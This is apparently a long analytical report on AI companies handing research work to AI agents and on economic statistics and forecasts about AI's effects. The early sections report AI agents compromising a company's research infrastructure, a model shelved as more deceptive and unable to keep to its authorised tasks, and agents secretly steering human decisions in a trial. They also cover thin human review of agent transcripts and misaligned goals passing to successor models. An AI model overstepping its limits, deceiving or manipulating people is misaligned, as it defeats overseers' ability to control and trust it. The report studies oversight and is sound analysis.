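OpenAI also halted some of its work after discovering in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a computing service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release, while other research continued.

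OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have hacking abilities at the most dangerous level in the company's framework. It confined work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

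A company can evidently restrict a dangerous model within days. But OpenAI warns that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls are introduced. The restrictions changed what its researchers worked on in August, but OpenAI reaffirmed its March 2028 target in the same post that described the pause.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

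Of all these cases, this is the best evidence that a frontier company will put safety ahead of a product launch. But much depended on OpenAI, which wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. If it had released the model, most outsiders could have tested it only afterwards. The decision ruled out one launch, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also doesn't in itself stop a company from using the model internally to help build the next one.

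### Work, review and decisions

People at a company made the decision in each of these cases, but it is a separate question how many decisions people still make. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report Apollo Research published in November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide this delegation into three parts: AI agents can do the work, check other agents' work, and make decisions, such as which questions to study and whether to start an expensive training run. They count the handoff as complete only when agents develop their own successors with no human involvement in any of the three.

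| What companies delegate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Claude writes more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase (November). | Agents put in 5.7 workdays for each human workday (November). |
| Review | People read about 50 of the 50 to 100 million agent transcripts produced each week. | People receive 0.001% to 0.01% of coding agents' sessions for review. |
| Decisions | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development work (August), up from under 1% in February. People approve the results. | People set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. |

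The figures for work done by AI agents are high, but they are weak evidence of who is in charge. OpenAI's ratio of agent running time to human working time was 3.1 as recently as mid-August. The ratio counts eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end as a full workday.

Human safety reviewers at Anthropic see at most about one in a million transcripts, which are records of what an agent did. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those after further filtering. Pistillo and colleagues calculated the total number of transcripts from these figures, which need careful interpretation because they cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

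People check more than a millionth of what agents produce, because researchers also look at the results they asked for and engineers review code. The Next Web reported that human code review had become the main constraint on Anthropic's engineering by June, so people were almost certainly still doing it. Reading only 50 transcripts could also be enough if the monitors pick the right ones. But people can't tell from those 50 what the monitors missed, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the human part of the process.

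The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It is the share of work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. On the level below, "AI collaborates", Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work it measured. More than 90% of the work is at "AI collaborates" or higher, so at least 64% must be collaboration.

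The rise to 26% does not show that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, including safety assessments and decisions about deployment, although Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way in their summary. An engineer who asks Claude to speed up a program, and approves the result, has let Claude lead a task but not decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues are more cautious in their detailed discussion, where they say that decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff, that people still set the overall direction, and that senior staff still make the major decisions to go ahead or stop.

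Evidence from OpenAI supports the cautious version. The company sorted the text that its coding agents produced by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs became much more common, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. Over the last six months of the data, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Measuring by amount of text probably understates planning, since choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than writing the code for it.

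An average can also hide how delegation is spread across projects. A figure of roughly 26% could mean that Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people doing a substantial part of each one, or that it led every task in a quarter of the projects, so that there were already whole lines of research in which nobody personally did any of the steps. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the second situation separately, as part of a proposed government standard on transparency.

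Apollo also writes that frontier companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. This overstates at least OpenAI's plans, because its 2028 target is a researcher that works under human supervision, and Apollo's own definition treats the handoff as incomplete while humans still supervise.

### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

People still make the major decisions in late 2026, but they may not continue to. The main reason to expect further delegation is Amdahl's law. When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't changed take up a larger share of the total time.

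Suppose a research project has five steps that each take a person 20 hours, and AI can do any of them in one hour.

| Steps that AI does | Length of the project | Speed compared with the start | Gain in speed from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1 | |
| One | 81 hours | 1.2 times | 23% |
| Two | 62 hours | 1.6 times | 31% |
| Three | 43 hours | 2.3 times | 44% |
| Four | 24 hours | 4.2 times | 79% |
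| All five | 5 hours | 20 times | 380% |

Handing over each step saves the same 19 hours, but the first handover makes the project only 23% faster, while the last makes it almost five times as fast. A manager who keeps one human step as a precaution therefore gives up a larger speedup than all the earlier handovers combined produced. If that step is a person checking the work, the check slows the project by a larger factor as more of the other steps are handed over, even though it takes no longer than before.

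Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Taken literally, that figure means a session could finish five times as fast if nobody had to respond. The real gain would be smaller, because a waiting agent costs little and the person it is waiting for may be busy with three other agents. OpenAI reports that growing numbers of its researchers run four or more agents at once.

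A company with no rivals could accept the slower pace that comes with keeping the human step, but one with a close rival has to worry that the rival will drop that step first. The worry is greater if the company believes, as frontier companies have said, that an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. At Elon Musk's company xAI, delegation sounds close to a goal. ABC News quotes Musk as saying in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as the company improves its models.

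Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. This suggests that the present amount of delegation is partly a response to rivals. The claim is also convenient for the company, because it shifts some of the responsibility for the delegation to others.

However, removing some human steps saves much more time than removing others. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and a committee needs two days to approve it. Removing the committee saves about 2% of the time. Now suppose an agent runs experiments that take an hour each and waits three hours for a person to approve the next one. Removing that approval makes the work four times as fast. So people are likely to lose the small, frequent approvals first. Keeping people involved in the rare, major decisions that Pistillo and colleagues worry about most adds very little time.

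Computing power also limits the effect. Once agents no longer have to wait for people, computing power may become the bottleneck, and removing another human step then gains nothing. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

But people can keep the right to decide and still lose much of their influence. A committee that approves a training run relies on test results, summaries and recommendations, which AI agents increasingly prepare. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The size of the agent's influence depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. Still, the trial suggests that a person's signature is weak evidence that they made the decision themselves, particularly if they have many other proposals to read.

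Companies could resist this by saying which decisions they will never delegate. Anthropic is considering a requirement for people to review and approve certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

### How much freedom the companies had

A choice is decisive only if a different choice would have changed the outcome. If OpenAI had never announced its targets, Anthropic would still have given Claude more of its research work, and xAI would presumably still have been removing people from the process. If any of several companies would have done much the same, no company determined the outcome alone.

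This makes each company's decisions look less decisive, but not the group's. If four companies each delegate because the other three do, any one of them can stop, but it will fall behind while the others keep delegating. Anthropic made this argument against pausing alone. Every frontier company can make the same argument, which explains why none of them stops, but it doesn't show that stopping together would be difficult or unwise.

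Investors could also slow a company down by refusing to fund it, since they still pay for most of the spending on chips. They seem unlikely to refuse over a company's internal delegation of research to AI. They mostly learn about it from the same announcements as everyone else, and an investor who expects automated research to be profitable has good reason to want more of it.

Chip supply is a firmer limit because no company can lift it by its own decision. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than is being made today. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028, but whether it has enough chips to meet it depends partly on factories and power stations it doesn't run.

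Governments can override a company's decision to release a model. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that in late June Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public because of a US export-control directive. Fable 5 was publicly known, but a regulator can't object to an internal AI system without first finding out that it exists. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which have to submit their trial plans before testing begins.

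Anthropic plans to narrow this gap by letting evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices and report incidents. This would give some outsiders valuable, timely knowledge of the company's choices, but that knowledge alone would not let them stop a decision.

### What it has taken to go back

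The reversals on record were quick and, judging by them, none of these choices was decisive. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. Moving most of Astra's chips to other models took about a week. The training pause lasted two weeks, and customers who would have had GPT-6.1 Astra in October got a later model in November.

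They were easy cases, though, because in each one the company reversed a recent choice for its own reasons and kept its general direction. Nobody has published an account of trying to take research work back from agents on a large scale. In August, Anthropic could presumably have gone back to how it worked in February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work. Most of the people who had worked that way were probably still there, though the work would have slowed down. Going back will probably get harder as the company hires people who have only worked with agents, and as more of its systems consist of code that no one on staff wrote.

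Pistillo and colleagues describe how going back could become much harder. Nobody can yet reliably ensure that a model has the goals its developers intend. If a model with the wrong goals helps train and test its successor, the successor and later models may end up with those goals too. The company would then have to work out which earlier model had gone wrong, discard everything that model had influenced and train again from there, since putting people back in charge of the latest model wouldn't fix the problem.

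They offer this as a risk and don't claim it has happened. If it did, the decisive choice might be an ordinary one, such as letting a model write the tests for the next version because the people who used to write them were busy. Managers could reverse it in an hour on the day they made it, but they might have no reason to until several models later.

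## What economic statistics show

The American economy was growing quickly while Anthropic and OpenAI were handing more of their research to agents. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, up from 2.2% in the spring, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

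That quarter's growth was strong but not unusual. James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that growth has averaged 3.1% a year since 1947. Working from the first estimate, he attributed most of the improvement over the spring to inventories, goods that firms have made but not yet sold. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts a rate of 4% for the spring of 2025 and only 0.2% for the end of that year.

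### Productivity and jobs

If AI were helping firms get a lot more done, it should show in productivity, or output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts productivity growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Output grew while total hours stayed the same. Growth over a whole year is less erratic and looks much more ordinary.

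| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| The latest year alone | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the decade before. But nearly half of the time since 2019 had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and growth in the latest year was barely above the average since 2019. If AI has recently added much to productivity growth, the contribution from other sources must have fallen by about as much.

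Productivity at non-financial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, while manufacturing productivity fell slightly. Workers' share of output dropped to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 5.0% rise and the drop in workers' share would be expected if companies were replacing staff with software, but also in a year of very high profits. Workers' share had already been drifting down for two decades before chatbots were used at work.

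US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The two figures come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment ought to be rising, although it can also fall because fewer people are looking for work.

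### How much comes from building data centres

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Some of that would have happened anyway, so he counts only the part above the earlier trend, which is 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that three quarters of this extra spending goes on imports, mostly computers. Imports don't add to American output, which leaves a contribution of about 0.3% of GDP. He got about the same figure from the model used by the Federal Reserve's staff, which allows for knock-on spending and higher interest rates.

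That effect was spread over more than two years, so the boom added little more than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year. Furman thinks rising share prices matter more, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. He estimates that the building boom alone has lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, and that the boom and the share prices together have lowered it by 0.3 points and raised GDP by 0.6%. He warns that these estimates come from only one model.

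Some estimates are much larger. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports one by Torsten Slok, chief economist of an investment firm. His estimate is hard to reconcile with Furman's figure unless it leaves out most of the imports. Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The same problem affects a popular measure of private demand, which rose at a rate of 5.8%, because it counts imported goods, such as a server from Taiwan, in full.

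The AI investment boom has changed what the economy builds more than how much it produces. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate in the third quarter, while housing investment shrank at a 3.3% rate. Furman finds that non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% over the past year. This is partly because the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which makes homes and offices more expensive to build.

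Building data centres explains little of this year's growth. The rest isn't necessarily due to the use of AI, since consumers also spent freely. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but says the effect is hard to see.

### What executives report

Firm surveys are an alternative to national totals. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

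According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years than it had so far, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. About two thirds of the cut would come from hiring fewer people. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3%, which is still less than 1% a year.

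The survey is good evidence against a large effect before 2026. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the researchers collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing more than three times as much code as at the end of 2025. The survey also asked about a three-year period, so the answers average in a long stretch when the tools were much worse.

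Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives at about the same time and got somewhat larger estimates. They calculated from the executives' answers about revenue and staff that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025 and would raise it by 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones in 2026.

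The official figures make that forecast look too high. American productivity grew by 2.4% in the latest year from all causes. If AI had contributed around two points of that, better equipment, better training and every other invention would have contributed almost nothing. The executives also thought AI had helped productivity more than their own revenue and staff numbers implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that some of the revenue hasn't arrived yet and some of the improvement is in quality. The executives may also be overestimating how much AI is helping them, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

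The finance executives expected AI to cut American employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%. That is about 42,000 jobs a month, close to the size of a routine revision to the employment figures. When the Labor Department published November's figures, for example, it lowered its earlier counts for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs, or 39,000 a month.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

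An effect too small to see in the whole workforce could still be large for one group. The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software engineering and customer service, with workers of the same age in occupations less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment in the more exposed group had fallen 16% relative to the less exposed group.

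In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June, the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations is 19%. This is a relative figure, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had risen from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would put the exposed occupations at 85. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, which is also how executives expect to make most of their cuts. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

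Several details point towards AI as the cause. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or allow for rising interest rates. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before generative AI existed. The last of these weaknesses is the most serious, because whatever caused the early divergence may have continued. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap.

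A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The study used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when the year's graduates were looking for work. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

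Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. A household survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect, though probably not a collapse. On balance, AI has likely made it harder to get a first job in a few occupations, though by less than 19%. Even a large effect in those occupations would barely change national employment, since most workers are older or work in other occupations.

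### What customers pay and what companies spend

AI companies' revenue has changed far more than anything in the national accounts. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year, and Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in three months. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain this growth, because there weren't enough chips. The price of renting a chip, which usually falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months.

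Todd likes revenue as a measure because customers don't pay for AI in order to raise its benchmark scores. Revenue is the best evidence that use is growing quickly, though it can't measure what customers gain.

Four of the largest technology companies plan as much as $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts the plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

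Ordinary firms spend very little on AI by comparison. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the typical small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the typical large one $258. If every American employer spent $300 per worker, the total would be about $40 billion, or a twentieth of Furman's estimate of spending on data centres. The comparison is crude, because it leaves out the heaviest users and because American data centres also serve consumers and foreign customers. Still, most data-centre construction evidently depends on what its backers expect customers to pay later.

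### Why effects arrive late

The usual explanation for a gap like this comes from the history of electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why American factories took so long to benefit much from electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, when electric motors supplied more than half of that power.

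The reason was the design of the factories. A steam engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts connected it to each machine. Owners put up buildings of several storeys to keep the shafts short, and arranged the machines by how much power they needed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But they needed new factories to do this, and few wanted to scrap old ones that still worked.

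A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor and kept its old layout. An hour and a half of use a week suggests that most firms are at this stage or have not yet reached it. Some of the delay should be shorter this time, because an office can switch to a new model overnight and doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out. But waiting can also be sensible, since a firm that redesigns its work around this year's model may have to do it again next year, whereas a motor bought in 1905 was still good in 1910.

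Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why measured productivity might even fall at first. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain people, reorganise data and redesign how they work. This effort is an investment, but statisticians mostly can't measure what it produces, so they record the hours spent on it and no output.

| Year | Staff making products | Staff redesigning the work | Output | Measured change in productivity |
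|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10 million | |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | $9.5 million | −5% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.5 million | +10.5% |

In the second year the firm seems to have become less productive, although it has developed a better way of working that will last for years. In the third year it seems to have improved by 10.5%, but the real gain since the start is 5%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after correcting for this kind of investment related to computers and software, American productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures.

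Something similar happened with computers. Fortune quotes the economist Robert Solow, who said in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

The J-curve can fit almost any productivity figure for 2026. Low productivity would mean that firms are investing, and high productivity that the investment is paying off. But the J-curve also implies that firms in the dip are putting in a lot of effort, and there is little sign of that. Measured productivity hasn't dipped, and the typical firm spends less than $400 per worker, mainly on subscriptions and services. That figure leaves out staff time spent on reorganising, so the evidence isn't conclusive. It does suggest that most firms haven't started the heavy investment. If so, the large effects are further away than optimists who cite the J-curve hope.

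### Why they are also seen late

Statisticians need time to measure an economic effect after it occurs. The third quarter ended on 30 September, but the first estimate of output came out on 29 October, the first estimate of productivity on 5 November, and the revised productivity figures in December. OpenAI's newest public models were the GPT-5.6 series when the quarter began. By the December revision, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Some data take far longer. Certain manufacturing benchmarks for 2022 and 2023 were first included in the December release.

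Early estimates of GDP growth can also be far off. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth for that quarter at 1.5%, and the next estimate was 2.2%.

| Growth at an annual rate | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output, April to June | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Output, July to September | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Productivity, July to September | 3.6% | 4.9% |
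| Manufacturing productivity, July to September | 0.3% | −0.5% |

The revision to output for July to September amounts to about 0.2% of GDP, compared with Furman's estimate of 0.3% for the entire data centre boom. Even the full-year growth figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* was revised to 2.4%. Revisions go both ways, as those for manufacturing show, so a first estimate can suggest an acceleration that never happened as easily as it can miss a real one.

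GDP also leaves out most of what people get for free. If someone used to pay a lawyer $200 to draft a letter and now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $200, though only the lawyer is worse off. With enough cases like this, AI could improve many people's lives while GDP stayed flat. This matters less for judging whether AI is transforming business, because when a firm uses AI to make and sell more goods with the same staff, GDP includes the extra sales.

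### Famous proofs and ordinary work

Mathematics gave a very different impression of 2026 than GDP did. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

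Neither result appears in the national accounts, except as salaries and computing time. Both show that AI can do the hardest intellectual work when a computer can check the answer, but most paid work can't be checked that way. In November, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), for which its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

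The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which makes it risky to have them check one another. They succeeded once, when two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch AI's test covers research, which is harder than most office work, and a single organisation set the tasks and the standard. But the test offers a second explanation for why the economic statistics show little change. If a report is 82% of the way to the standard, someone who could have written it still has to find and fix the remaining problems, so the firm saves only some time. On this account, the models aren't yet good enough at ordinary work to change the economy much, and faster adoption wouldn't help a great deal. This fits the distinction Cunningham and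 colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week can't be getting all they could from it, so adoption is slow even where the models are good enough. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, firms could realise gains over several years with no further progress in AI. If the models' weaknesses are the main obstacle, the economy could change quite suddenly when a company fixes them.

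### Unchanged, changing unseen or visibly changing

The investment boom is visible in share prices, electricity bills and local votes against data centres, but it is spending on AI itself, so it doesn't count as a broad transformation. The effects of using AI are harder to see. One sign that Soto and colleagues suggest watching for, a lasting change in the job market for exposed groups, has partly appeared among young workers in some occupations, though its cause is disputed. Investment has soared, but productivity is growing about as fast as it has since 2019. Another sign is the most exposed industries pulling ahead of the rest. The 5% gain at corporations outside finance might be an early case, but that category is far too broad to tell.

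The economy is changing, but so far the change is small and mostly unseen. Productivity figures give a rough idea of how large the hidden effect could be. If productivity would have grown 2.3% without AI, its average since 2019, then AI added about 0.1 percentage points in the latest year. If growth would have fallen back to the 1.5% average of the decade before, AI added 0.9 points. The true figure could be outside that range if something else was holding productivity down, but firms' own reports for 2025 fall inside it.

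An effect of that size would be valuable, and over ten years it would be large, but it is far below the 15% annual growth in the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled. Delays, revisions and free chatbots couldn't hide growth that fast for long, though they could easily hide the first year or two of a slower change. For now, economists can't point to anything in the national figures that matches the speed-up measured inside Anthropic.

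## What forecasters and researchers expect

Economic statistics describe the past. Judging whether the economy will catch up with the AI companies or fall further behind requires forecasts, which are weaker evidence. Researchers and forecasters have answered many questions about automated AI research and about AI's effects on society, but usually in different surveys that use different definitions.

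### Whether companies will keep their best models

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and most of the others were academics. The team had invited 182 people, so the 25 who agreed probably cared about the subject more than most. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

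In the abstract, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, however, 20 people gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, and only ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The two counts may measure slightly different things, but the safer figure is half of those who gave a clear answer.

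People who expected companies to keep their models secret mostly argued that a released model would help rivals and that chips serving customers can't also run experiments. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do as much work as researchers paid $1 million. As a reason to release models, a startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue.

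Both groups have been partly right. The companies have kept selling very capable models, but METR found unreleased ones at Anthropic whose scores raised its estimate of the company's pace. One PhD student had predicted an outcome in between, in which companies keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained from them. That would be enough to support the timing claim, because a company needs only a few months of exclusive use of a model to help build the next one.

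### Dates for automated research

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. METR asked how likely it was that effective compute, the measure in Davidson's model, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median expert gave this tripling of the pace a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

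METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. So both groups thought that even if AI could outperform people at long research projects, it probably wouldn't triple the pace of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this doesn't show whether the forecasts were right, because the pilot used an earlier baseline and the tripling would have to last for two years.

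In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He bases this mainly on benchmark trends and puts the chance by 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Clark forecasts a model "fully training its successor". His own definition is a little weaker, a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company could have such a system and still make people approve every important step, so the forecast covers what AI could do but not what companies will allow. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed was certain that companies would try to remove people "by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

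### Dates for the wider economy

The forecast that people most often set against dates like Clark's comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked them about a commercially available AI that meets two conditions:

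1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much as a person to run.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Because these dates assume it happens this century, the experts' overall chance of it happening by 2050 is only about 40%.

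The institute's milestone is a very demanding test of what AI can do. The economy could change long before AI passes it, and the experts on the panel apparently expect this. The gap of about two decades between Clark's 2028 and these medians may therefore overstate how far automated research would come ahead of economic change. The table combines the experts' answers from the spring with one answer from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025.

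| Event | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|
| AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 |
| Three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 |
| AI matters at least as much as a "technology of the century", such as electricity | 70% chance by 2040 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |

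The experts think an AI as important as electricity will probably arrive a decade before one that beats top professionals at everything. The earlier AI would surely show up in economic statistics eventually, so the 2050 median for the later one is a poor estimate of when the economy will visibly change.

### Why these dates don't show the order

Much of the apparent gap between the dates comes from disagreement between the people who gave them. Clark works at a company that is automating its own research. Most economists who study AI's effects don't consider recursive self-improvement at all, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*.

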